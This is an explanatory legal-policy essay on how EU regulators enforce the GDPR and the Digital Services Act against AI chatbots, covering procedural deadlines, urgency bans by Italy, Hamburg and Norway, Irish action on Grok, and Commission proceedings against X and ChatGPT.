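Meta had already asked the Irish High Court to postpone its own appeal against a different decision of the Irish authority until the EU courts ruled on the WhatsApp case, and the High Court agreed. In May 2025 the Irish Court of Appeal overturned the postponement, partly because the two cases did not raise identical issues. A company challenging the same decision in both the Irish and EU courts would probably have a better argument for delay.

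### Deadlines from April 2027

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), sets time limits for the stage before the draft. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. Its deadlines for investigations cover only complaints lodged, and inquiries opened, after that later date. The Irish authority would therefore have no fixed deadline for the teacher's complaint, which she made in December 2026, but it would have one if a colleague of hers complained about the same chatbot in May 2027.

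| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority that received the complaint passes it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| The presumed lead authority confirms that it is in charge, or refers a dispute about this to the Board | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority sends its peers a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| The peers comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 if the lead authority extends the period |
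| The lead authority sends its draft decision | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 more in exceptional cases |
| The lead authority revises a disputed draft or refers it to the Board | 3 months after the period for objections |
| The Board checks whether the objections are valid, before its time to decide starts to run | 4 weeks |

The lead authority has 12 months to produce a draft in simpler cases, where the scope is clear and earlier decisions offer guidance. It must use the longer procedure if any other authority concerned objects within two weeks.

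The most important addition is the summary of key issues, which sets out the main facts, the rules the company may have broken and, where possible, the measures the lead authority is considering. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision before it writes a draft, which the procedure did not previously require. The French authority could use this early in the colleague's case to make the Irish authority examine how the company built the chatbot as well as what happened to one picture.

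At this stage, the Board can decide only the scope, and only in cases that began with a complaint. It also needs a summary from the lead authority, which can delay this vote by sending the summary late, much as it can delay the main vote today.

If none of the other authorities comments on the scope of an investigation within the few weeks allowed, or if they reach agreement on it, they generally cannot object to the scope after seeing the draft decision. They can still object if the lead authority has not investigated what was agreed, or if new information reveals a significant risk. In the longer procedure, this narrows the kind of objection that the General Court had approved months earlier. A small authority with few AI specialists will have to notice what is missing from a short summary before anyone has finished investigating.

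**Early resolution** is a quicker way to close complaints about individual rights, such as the right to see one's data or have it erased. If the authority has evidence that the infringement has ended, it tells the complainant that her complaint no longer has a purpose. If she doesn't object within four weeks, the authority treats the complaint as resolved. The authority decides on its own that the problem is over. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, an Irish law firm's guide, points out that this differs from amicable resolution in Ireland, where the authority helps the two sides to agree.

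Suppose the colleague asks the company to erase her picture, gets no reply and complains, and the company then deletes it. The authority could offer to close her complaint through early resolution, even though the chatbot is still undressing other people in pictures. If she did not object, no other authority could object to a draft closing the complaint. The Irish authority could still investigate the chatbot, but the closed complaint would no longer oblige it to act. She would do better to also complain that the company had no legal basis for making the picture, because early resolution does not cover that.

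### When the lead authority misses a deadline

A draft decision is still valid if the lead authority submits it late. This is sensible, since a company should not escape a fine because its regulator was slow, but it means the authority has to bear the consequences of the delay.

The Regulation sets deadlines for an authority's draft and final decisions. A court deciding whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint must consider whether the authority missed either deadline. A missed deadline is not conclusive, but the complainant can cite it as evidence.

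When the lead authority extends its 15-month deadline, another authority can warn it that people's rights need protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the authority that gave the warning can also adopt a temporary measure in its own country without having to prove that the matter is urgent.

By its wording, this second rule applies only if the lead authority has formally extended the deadline. If it lets the first 15 months pass without asking for more time, the other authorities would have to prove urgency in the ordinary way. The drafters probably did not intend to favour a less diligent authority. Until a court or the Board says otherwise, a lead authority that wants to avoid intervention has a reason not to ask for an extension.

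Neither consequence moves the case to another authority, however late the lead authority is, and the Board still has no draft decision to vote on.

### Whether the Regulation repairs the system

Pingen (2026) writes in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* that supporters expect better cooperation and a more efficient and predictable procedure. Fifteen months, or even 27, is far shorter than the seven years that the complaint about Meta's databases took to reach a preliminary draft. The lead authority can no longer reject a complaint as inadmissible once the authority that received it has accepted it. Every complaint must lead to a decision that a court can review, which should make it harder to treat a settled complaint as withdrawn, as Irish law does now.

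The Board will also have to publish the number of cases opened and closed, and the average length of concluded cases. This would make disputes like the one over the 98 percent figure easier to settle, although the average leaves out cases that are still open.

Critics agree that the old system was too slow, but doubt that the new rules will fix it. In *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, acknowledged some improvements but warned that the final text might entrench old problems and create new ones. noyb, the Vienna privacy group that brought the 2018 complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, considers the procedure too complicated and the deadlines too long, and argues that companies get stronger procedural rights than complainants.

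The text supports part of that last criticism. Before the Board votes on a disputed draft, it must let the company comment on any new facts or legal arguments. It must give the complainant the same opportunity only if the vote could lead to the rejection of her complaint. Some of the difference is justified because companies have more to lose from a decision that can include a large fine. But a complainant may also have something useful to say when the Board is about to narrow her case without rejecting it.

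The criticism that the process takes too long is stronger. If the colleague complained at the start of May 2027, the Irish authority could take until late July to confirm that it was in charge. With a full extension, its draft would be due in October 2029. If other authorities objected and the Board used all its time, the final decision could come in July 2030 even if everyone met their deadlines. A dispute over scope or a round of revised drafts would add more time. Without the extension, the process could end a year earlier, which is still more than two years after the complaint.

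That period is far too long for a chatbot that harms new people every day, though it may be tolerable for a dispute about the wording of a privacy policy. The company could replace the underlying model several times before the Board voted. For such harms, the Regulation may help mainly by pressing the lead authority to show other authorities early what it is investigating.

The first 15-month deadlines will expire in the second half of 2028. Until then, it will not be clear whether lead authorities treat the extra year as an exception or as part of the normal timetable.

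## Emergency action by a regulator that is not in charge

Under the ordinary procedure, a complaint made in 2027 about a chatbot that digitally undresses people might not produce a final decision until 2030. The GDPR has a faster route for emergencies. The French authority could order the company to stop in France before the Irish regulator had drafted a decision, but the order could last only three months. The French authority would have to go to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a longer order or one that applied outside France. By the end of 2025, the Board had made two urgent binding decisions, and in one of them it refused the request.

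### How the urgency route works

Article 66 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets an authority adopt provisional measures in exceptional circumstances, when it considers that it must act urgently to protect people's rights and freedoms. It can do so without the draft, the objections and the vote. The measures have legal effect only in its own territory, for a stated period of up to three months. The authority must tell the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission what it did and why.

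If the authority thinks lasting measures are also urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board then has two weeks to decide and needs only a simple majority. An authority that has taken no measures of its own can also go to the Board if it thinks another regulator has failed to act appropriately in an urgent case, according to *Urgency Procedure* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This second route is the clearest case of fallback enforcement because another regulator's inaction triggers it, but both of the Board's urgent decisions began with a national ban.

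Urgency is hard to prove, but Article 61(8) sometimes removes the need to prove it. Any authority can formally ask another for assistance, such as an investigation. The other authority has a month to report its results or progress. If it does not, the law presumes that the matter is urgent, and the requesting authority can impose provisional measures and take the case to the Board.

The Irish Data Protection Commission received 1,015 requests for mutual assistance in 2025, about four every working day, so it could easily miss a deadline by accident. It could probably also defeat the presumption with a short progress report.

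If the French authority sends the Irish authority a formal request about the chatbot on 10 December 2026 and gets no reply, it could ban the processing in France from mid-January without proving urgency. An order for the whole EU might follow by the spring. The request takes only one letter, so the French authority should send it on the first day, even if it expects a reply.

### Why Hamburg lost and Norway won

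In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new terms of service. By April Hamburg's data protection authority was moving to stop Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, from using WhatsApp data for its own purposes. In *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*, Meyer (2021) took this as a sign that European regulators were losing patience with Ireland. Hamburg imposed a three-month ban in May.

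Johannes Caspar, the head of the Hamburg authority, pointed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and a recent leak of 533 million Facebook profiles. According to Private Internet Access' *Bad news for Facebook on two fronts* (2021), he also argued that the September 2021 federal election made the danger more concrete, because nearly 60 million people in Germany used WhatsApp and advertisers would want to influence voters.

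The Board turned Hamburg down in July. It found that Hamburg had demonstrated neither an infringement nor urgency, and said the Irish authority should investigate instead (EDPB, 2021). WhatsApp's public information and the companies' statements were too contradictory for the Board to establish what Facebook was actually doing with the data. The new terms had the same main problems as the old ones, so introducing them did not by itself create an emergency. Hamburg also could not rely on the presumption of urgency, because it had not shown that Ireland had failed to answer a formal request.

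Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA), had a much easier case to prove. The Irish authority had ordered Meta to comply with the Board's December 2022 ruling that user contracts could not justify behavioural advertising, and later found that Meta had not, according to *EDPB Publishes Urgent Binding Decision Banning Meta's Behavioral Advertising Within the EEA* (2023) by the compliance company Clym. On 14 July 2023 Norway banned the advertising on its own territory for three months, and in September it asked the Board for a permanent ban across the EEA.

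The Board agreed on 27 October, only fifteen weeks after Norway's ban, in EDPB's *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023* (2023). According to the Board's press release, reprinted in EFDPO's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023), the Board gave the Irish authority two weeks to impose a ban across the EEA. It also held that the presumption of urgency applied, because Ireland had not given the required response to a Norwegian request in time.

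Hamburg's evidence of urgency concerned what Facebook might do before an election, while Norway could show that Meta was still breaking the law months after regulators had told it to stop. The emergency procedure therefore worked as a way to enforce a conclusion that regulators had already reached, and even then only five years after the first complaints about Meta's legal basis.

This is discouraging for AI cases, because the Board has rarely ruled on the conduct beforehand. The Lyon teacher's case would still be stronger than Hamburg's was, because the French authority could gather evidence by testing the chatbot.

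### Italy and the chatbots without a lead authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against AI companies sooner than its peers. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, a San Francisco company, to stop processing Italians' data through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. The Garante was worried about children because Replika did not check users' ages. The Garante later suspended the order, subject to conditions, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

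The Garante next acted against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made certain changes. Chiara (2025) says these included publishing a privacy policy. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

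Neither company had a lead authority at the time, so the Garante could issue both orders under its ordinary powers, without the three-month limit that applies under Article 66. The Garante was therefore acting as a first-line regulator in Italy's best-known emergency actions, which provide little evidence of how well the GDPR's fallback route works.

OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary six days before the ban. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and continued them. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The failings it cited included having no legal basis for training ChatGPT.

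### What the Rome court did with the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The ruling relies on a 2019 Board opinion, which advises that a case moves to the new lead authority if the company creates a main establishment in the EEA while the case is pending. Only a final decision settles which authority is competent. The Garante answered that this applied to continuing infringements, which it had sent to Dublin, and that it had kept those OpenAI had completed before February 2024. In support, it cited the Board's statement that the question concerned "mainly" continuing infringements.

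The judge took "mainly" to mean that the opinion covered completed infringements as well. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the infringement before it could decide which authority was allowed to examine it, and one case could be split among several authorities. The judge added that none of the exceptions for other authorities, including Article 66, applied, and that other regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

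*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis published on the European Law Blog, disputes this. It argues that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. If so, the judgment took the case from Italy and left no authority able to pursue it. A company under investigation in a dozen countries could then end every case about its past conduct by opening an office in the EU shortly before the first fine.

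The judge's reading fits the Board's opinion better than the Garante's did, because the opinion provides for pending cases to continue under the new lead authority. But the judge assumed that the new authority can decide those cases, without explaining why it could. The Irish authority could test this assumption by opening a case on ChatGPT's launch. The Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

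Escaping a regulator's authority this way also takes longer than it sounds. Almost eleven months passed between the creation of OpenAI's Irish company and its recognition. Italy could have issued a valid final decision at any point in that time, but did not. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and several German states had also opened investigations, but Cross-Border Data Forum found that none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

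The Garante may not have given up on the fine. On its website, it has replaced the fine decision, Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), with a notice that describes the decision as only "temporarily removed". The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban, and OpenAI had long since made the changes the Garante demanded.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become popular, also had no lead authority when Italy's Garante questioned it in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante banned it from processing Italians' data within days, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. About a dozen European authorities have been investigating DeepSeek in parallel.

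### Ireland and Grok

X's lead authority is the Irish regulator, which in August 2024 asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Cross-Border Data Forum says this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed within days to suspend the processing and made that commitment permanent in September, which ended the case.

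The undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 and did not settle whether X could train on other posts. The privacy group noyb, which filed complaints in nine countries, accused the Irish authority of again being unwilling to enforce the GDPR fully, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*. The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry in April 2025 that covered whether the training was lawful.

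The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry in February 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people. It is examining how X handled Europeans' personal data, including children's, when Grok created the images and X published them. The European Commission had already opened a case under the Digital Services Act in January. Neither Irish inquiry appears to have produced a decision yet.

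Outside these inquiries, the authority has got quicker results by negotiating. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reported that in November 2026 X suspended AI training on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected, after the Irish authority asked it to stop. On 4 December the authority announced that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages and emails read by AI agents. This followed "recent weeks" of talks, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

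These commitments came quickly and apply wherever the authority is the lead regulator, which no Italian order could achieve. But they are hard for anyone else to check, because the authority has published neither the companies' names nor the terms. A French official would not know which companies to test or what they had promised.

### Does a missing lead authority explain the speed?

The Italian cases suggest that national regulators act fastest when no other authority is in charge, but the wider record fits this pattern less clearly. The intervals in this table are only a rough guide because their starting points differ.

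| Case | Lead authority | First restriction | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's terms, 2021 | Ireland | Hamburg's three-month ban | 4 months after WhatsApp announced the terms |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | None | Italy's ban | 10 days after the data breach, 4 months after launch |
| Meta's advertising, 2023 | Ireland | Norway's three-month ban | 6 months after Ireland ordered Meta to comply |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Ireland | Pause agreed with Ireland | Before the training began |
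| Grok's training, 2024 | Ireland | X's undertaking to the High Court | 3 months after the processing began |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | None | Italy's ban | About 3 weeks after the app's release |

The 2024 Meta case fits worst. Meta planned to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the Irish authority persuaded it to wait before the processing started. Meta went ahead nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some technical safeguards. Italy, by comparison, acted on ChatGPT four months after its launch. A lead authority that talks to companies regularly may hear of a plan early, but an authority without that relationship cannot.

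All the fast bans in cases without a lead authority also came from Italy. The absence of a lead authority gave around thirty authorities the same power over ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but most investigated without issuing a ban. The fast bans also required a regulator that was unusually willing to act.

Italy's handling of two similar cases is the best evidence that the permission matters. In October 2025 the Garante blocked Clothoff, an app for undressing people in photographs whose operator was registered in the British Virgin Islands. When Grok was producing similar pictures a few months later, the Garante issued a warning and said it was working with the Irish authority. The regulator was the same and the harm was similar, but only X had a lead authority. Part of the difference may be that Grok is also a general chatbot, so a ban would have blocked many lawful uses.

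Article 66 would have allowed Italy to go further against Grok for three months. Authorities seem reluctant to use it even when they have a case in mind. In May 2025 Hamburg prepared an urgent order against Meta's AI training, then dropped it after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. Hamburg no longer thought a separate emergency procedure for Germany was appropriate. An authority that imposes a ban alone has to defend it alone in court, and the company can resume after three months unless the authority persuades the Board to support the ban.

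### The objection that lone action splits the market

The one-stop-shop exists so that a company does not face different orders in every country. When Italy banned ChatGPT, Italians lost access for about a month while people in neighbouring countries kept it, although the privacy problems were the same. If several authorities had issued bans with different conditions, OpenAI might have had to run several versions of ChatGPT or withdraw from all of those countries. Small developers, which are less able than large ones to afford the lawyers, might stay out of Europe.

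The ChatGPT ban did less damage than this suggests, because OpenAI could meet Italy's demands with changes that also benefited users elsewhere. Article 66 is also designed to limit most of the damage. Its measures expire, and an authority that wants to go further has to persuade its peers, who can refuse, as they did with Hamburg.

The objection is stronger when a company has no lead authority. Italy's ban on DeepSeek had lasted more than a year by March 2026, while the app remained available in other member states. Without a draft decision from a lead authority, the other authorities have no vote on the ban. The GDPR is therefore least strict about a regulator acting alone when the company has no lead authority.

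In the teacher's case, a temporary French ban would be worth some inconsistency between countries. It is bad for the single market if a chatbot can digitally undress people in only one of France and Italy, but it is worse if it can do so in both until 2030. The case for acting alone is weaker when the harm is not urgent and the law is unclear, as with much of the argument over training data, because the question is unlikely to be settled within three months and the company can resume afterwards.

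## How the European Commission takes over under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can take over a case from national regulators. Once it opens proceedings against a very large platform, national regulators lose their power over the suspected infringement, and the Commission decides the case itself. Under the GDPR, other authorities can overrule the Irish authority but cannot take a cross-border case away from it.

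Whether this would help the teacher in Lyon depends on the size of the chatbot's public feed. If the feed were below the threshold for very large platforms, the Commission could only ask the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, to look at the case again.

### Why the largest platforms went to Brussels

Under its original proposal of December 2020, the Commission would have been mainly a fallback enforcer. It could have opened proceedings against a very large platform if, for example, the home country's regulator had ignored a request to act or had asked for help. The final law has no such condition. In the preamble to the *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Parliament and Council justified the Commission's larger role by the reach of these services and the difficulty of supervising them.

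Another reason was that large companies are concentrated in a few countries, as Mattioli describes. The European Commission's list of very large services, updated in November 2026, has 28 current entries, of which 17 are based in Ireland and six in the Netherlands. The backlog of GDPR cases in Dublin was probably the best argument against repeating the arrangement.

Dropping the condition also meant the Commission did not have to prove that a national regulator had failed before stepping in. The drawback is that the Commission is now often the first-line regulator for the largest platforms, and no higher regulator can replace it.

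### Who can enforce which duty

Article 56 of the DSA divides enforcement by the size of the service and the type of duty. Ordinary duties include dealing with reports of illegal content and not designing a website to deceive its users. Very large services have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks they pose to society, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data.

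| Situation | Who can enforce the DSA |
|---|---|
| Smaller service | The home country only |
| Very large service, ordinary duties | The Commission, and the home country until the Commission opens proceedings for the same infringement |
| Very large service, extra duties | The Commission only |
| No EU office, but a legal representative in the EU | The representative's country takes the place of the home country |
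| No EU office and no representative | Every member state, and also the Commission if the service is very large |

France could therefore enforce the DSA against the chatbot company only if the company had neither an office nor a representative in the EU. France would then have to notify the other EU countries and avoid punishing the company twice for the same conduct.

### How a takeover works

The Commission needs only to suspect an infringement to open proceedings against a company. Under Article 66, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, it notifies that company, the European Board for Digital Services and every national Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinators must hand over any evidence they have. They lose their own powers over the infringement, but the Commission can ask them to investigate on its behalf.

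Under Article 65, a coordinator in another country can ask the Commission to assess a very large platform. The French coordinator, Arcom, for example, could do so if it suspected a breach of the extra duties, or systematic breaches of other duties that seriously affected people in France. The Commission has no deadline for answering and does not have to open a case.

The Commission also has no deadline for finishing proceedings, and the national regulator does not get its powers back when the Commission is slow. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X that covered, among other things, how the platform handles reports of illegal content. It has since decided other parts of that case, but not this part. If the teacher's picture had appeared on X and the company had ignored her reports, the Irish regulator could not have enforced the same duty for her at any point in the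 last three years.

The Irish regulator can still pursue X for a different infringement. In November 2025 it opened an investigation into X's internal system for handling users' complaints, which the Commission's proceedings did not cover.

### Smaller services stay with the national regulator

A case about a smaller service can also reach the Commission, but the Commission cannot take it over. Suppose the chatbot's feed has 5 million users in the EU and Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, has done nothing. Under Article 58, Arcom can send it a request, as can the Board on behalf of three coordinators whose residents are affected. The Irish regulator must reply within two months with its assessment and any measures it has taken or plans to take. If it asks for more information, the two-month period pauses until the information arrives.

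Article 60 allows a joint investigation instead. The Irish regulator would lead it and should normally finish within three months. The Board can recommend a joint investigation if three coordinators request it.

The Board may refer the matter to the Commission if the Irish regulator misses its deadline, if the Board disagrees with the regulator's answer, or if the regulator does not start a joint investigation that the Board recommended. The Commission then has two months to assess the case. According to Prighter's copy of Article 59, if the Commission finds the Irish response inadequate, it sends its views to the regulator and asks it to review the matter. The regulator must take the measures needed to ensure compliance, take "utmost account" of the Commission's views, and report back within two months.

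If Arcom made a request on 15 December 2026, the Irish regulator would therefore reply by mid-February 2027, the Commission would complete its assessment by mid-April, and the Irish regulator would report by mid-June. This assumes that nobody asks for more information and that the Board refers the case on the first day it can. After six months, the teacher's case would still be with the Irish regulator. If that regulator refused to act, the Commission could take Ireland to the Court of Justice for breaching EU law, but it could not fine the chatbot company.

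This procedure is faster but weaker than its GDPR equivalent. The deadlines run from the first request, so the Irish regulator cannot block the process by never producing a draft. But data protection authorities can bind one another by a vote under the GDPR, while the DSA's Board and the Commission can only press the national regulator to reconsider.

No referral under Article 59 appears to have become public. Coordinators may be settling these matters informally, or the threat of a referral may be enough. They may also see little point in a procedure that sends the case back to the regulator that first handled it.

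### Countries with no working coordinator

Referral requires a regulator in the home country. Every member state had to appoint a coordinator and give it powers by 17 February 2024. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Coordinators*, the Commission opened infringement procedures that year against 13 of the 27 member states.

In April the Commission sent formal letters to Estonia, Poland and Slovakia, which had not named a coordinator, and to Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal, which had named one without giving it the necessary powers. In July it wrote to Belgium, which had no coordinator, and to Spain, Croatia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, whose coordinators lacked powers. It wrote to Bulgaria in December. Luxembourg and the Netherlands are two of the three countries where large technology companies are concentrated, so their delay left some large companies, as well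 as small local websites, without a fully equipped regulator.

After the letters arrived, Estonia and Slovakia appointed and empowered their coordinators by the end of the year. Other governments did not, and in May 2025, nearly 15 months after the deadline, the Commission decided to take Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice.

These cases put pressure on governments but don't directly affect companies. While a country has no coordinator, the Commission can't step in to supervise the smaller services based there. People who live there have no coordinator to receive their complaints, and coordinators in other countries have one fewer coordinator to join them when they need three to get the Board to make a request.

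### What the Commission has done with its cases

The Commission's record with very large services is much easier to assess, because the Commission publishes the main dates in its cases. The table shows six of these cases, including all three that had ended in fines by early December 2026.

| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: deceptive design and transparency | December 2023 | After 7 months | €120 million fine after almost 2 years |
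| AliExpress | March 2024 | After 15 months | €550 million fine after 28 months |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | None | Binding commitments after 3½ months |
| Facebook and Instagram | April 2024 | After 18 months | No final decision after 31 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | After 9 months | €200 million fine after 19 months |
| Grok on X | January 2026 | None | No final decision after 10 months |

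The Commission issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, against X, for breaches that had little to do with AI. It objected to the blue checkmarks that X sells, which could mislead users about who had been verified. It also found that X's public library of advertisements left out key information, such as clear details of who had paid, and that X did not give researchers proper access to public data. X had to submit corrective measures or risk further penalties, according to the journal eucrim. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026. The plan covers transparency and researchers' access to data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X is asking the General Court to annul the decision to fine it.

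The Grok case is a better test of what a takeover can do about AI. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) says users of X made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026.

The Commission had been asking X about Grok since September 2025, partly because the chatbot had produced antisemitic posts that summer. On 26 January 2026 it opened proceedings to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining whether X sent the Commission a risk report before launching features that could seriously change those risks. At the same time, it widened its older investigation of X's recommendation system, which X was planning to base on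 Grok.

According to the Commission's press release, reprinted by IT-Online, opening the case relieved national regulators of their powers over the suspected infringements. In practice they lost very little, because the duties under investigation are extra ones for very large services, which only the Commission could ever have enforced. The Irish regulator is helping with the investigation.

The Commission had published no findings by early December. Vergnolle's research suggests that part of the case should be straightforward. X has produced three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case, though X could argue that it is a separate product. The Commission should also be able to tell from its files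 whether X ever sent the advance report.

Ten months without findings is not unusual for the Commission. It took almost as long with Temu and much longer with AliExpress and Meta. But it has moved faster when it chose to. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and made the withdrawal binding that August.

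In the Grok case, the Commission said only that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes. X had announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing, which may be why the Commission did not impose them. A published test of X's restrictions would have helped show whether they were enough.

### ChatGPT is now a very large search engine

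On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first stand-alone AI chatbot on the Commission's list. ChatGPT had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation.

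The Commission took over ChatGPT when it designated the service, not when ChatGPT crossed the threshold. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, and the Commission designated it ten months later. Until then, ChatGPT was an ordinary search engine under the DSA, and the Irish regulator was responsible for it. A fast-growing AI service can therefore spend more than a year above the threshold before the extra duties apply.

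The designation may also not cover all of ChatGPT. The 159.1 million are people who use ChatGPT to search the web, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too.

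Vergnolle makes the same argument about Grok and X. If the Commission adopted it in the Grok case, OpenAI would find it harder to leave ordinary conversations out of its risk assessment. This would matter to someone in the teacher's position, because a person who wants to undress a colleague in a photograph uploads the picture and types a request, with no need to search the web.

### Can Washington stop a case?

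The Commission supervises the largest platforms on the assumption that it is harder to influence than a regulator in Dublin. But it also runs the EU's trade policy, so the American government, which regards the DSA as censorship and an attack on American companies, can use trade to put pressure on it. The Commission delayed decisions on Apple and Meta after tariff threats. Those decisions came under a different law, but the same commissioners decide DSA cases.

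On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's court challenge to the €120 million fine. Brett Shumate, a senior department official, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that were not present or operating in its jurisdiction. X's provider in the EU is an Irish company, but this does not settle how far the Commission's power extends over the rest of the group.

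Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" and would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). He did not expect the dispute to affect relations with Washington, including the tariff talks, saying that "nothing will change because of a DSA case". His reply does not address critics' greater worry, that the trade talks will delay a DSA case.

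The enforcement record is a better reply, though it is mixed. Two of the three fines, worth €750 million together, went to the Chinese-owned marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. X, the only American company the Commission has fined under the DSA, received the smallest. The difference could mean that the Commission is going easy on American companies, or that selling illegal products is a more serious breach than keeping a poor library of advertisements. As EU Law Analysis (2025) points out, the fines on Chinese companies do at least answer the American complaint that the Act exists only to punish US firms.

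The Commission is still pursuing American companies. On 3 December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This was the Commission's fourth set of preliminary findings about Facebook or Instagram in 14 months. Preliminary findings have little effect on a company until a final decision follows, and Meta has not received one. But TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, also has four sets of findings without a final decision, so the delay is not limited to American firms.

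On this evidence, the Commission is slow with almost everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether trade policy has made it slower with X, a doubt that is itself damaging. National coordinators must act with "complete independence" and take no instructions from any other public authority, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but the same commissioners are responsible for both the Commission's enforcement staff and its trade negotiators, so the treaties cannot keep the two separate. An independent agency like the one Zenner and Koomen propose would remove that conflict.

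### If the Commission does not act

The options depend on whether the Commission has opened proceedings. If it has not, Coimisiún na Meán can still enforce the ordinary duties against a very large platform based in Ireland. For example, it could order the platform to deal properly with the teacher's reports, but not to reassess the risks of its image generator. Arcom could not order the platform to do either.

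Once the Commission has opened proceedings, no national regulator can enforce the DSA for the same infringement. Authorities can still use other laws, as the Irish data protection authority and French prosecutors are doing with Grok. The AI Act provides a less independent check, because its AI Office is part of the Commission.

The remaining option is to sue the Commission for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to bring the case. If the court agrees with the claimant, it will declare the inaction unlawful, and the Commission must then comply with the judgment. The court will not itself decide the case against the platform.

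An action against the Commission for failure to act is difficult to win unless the Commission had a duty to act. Under Article 66 of the DSA, it "may" open proceedings but does not have to. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader tried to make the Commission pursue France for breaking EU law, and the Court of Justice held that the Commission was free to decide whether to do so. The same reasoning would probably apply to proceedings against a platform. The Commission can also end an action for failure to act by answering the letter asking it to act, even if it refuses. The claimant would then have to challenge the refusal, and the Commission's discretion would again be an obstacle.

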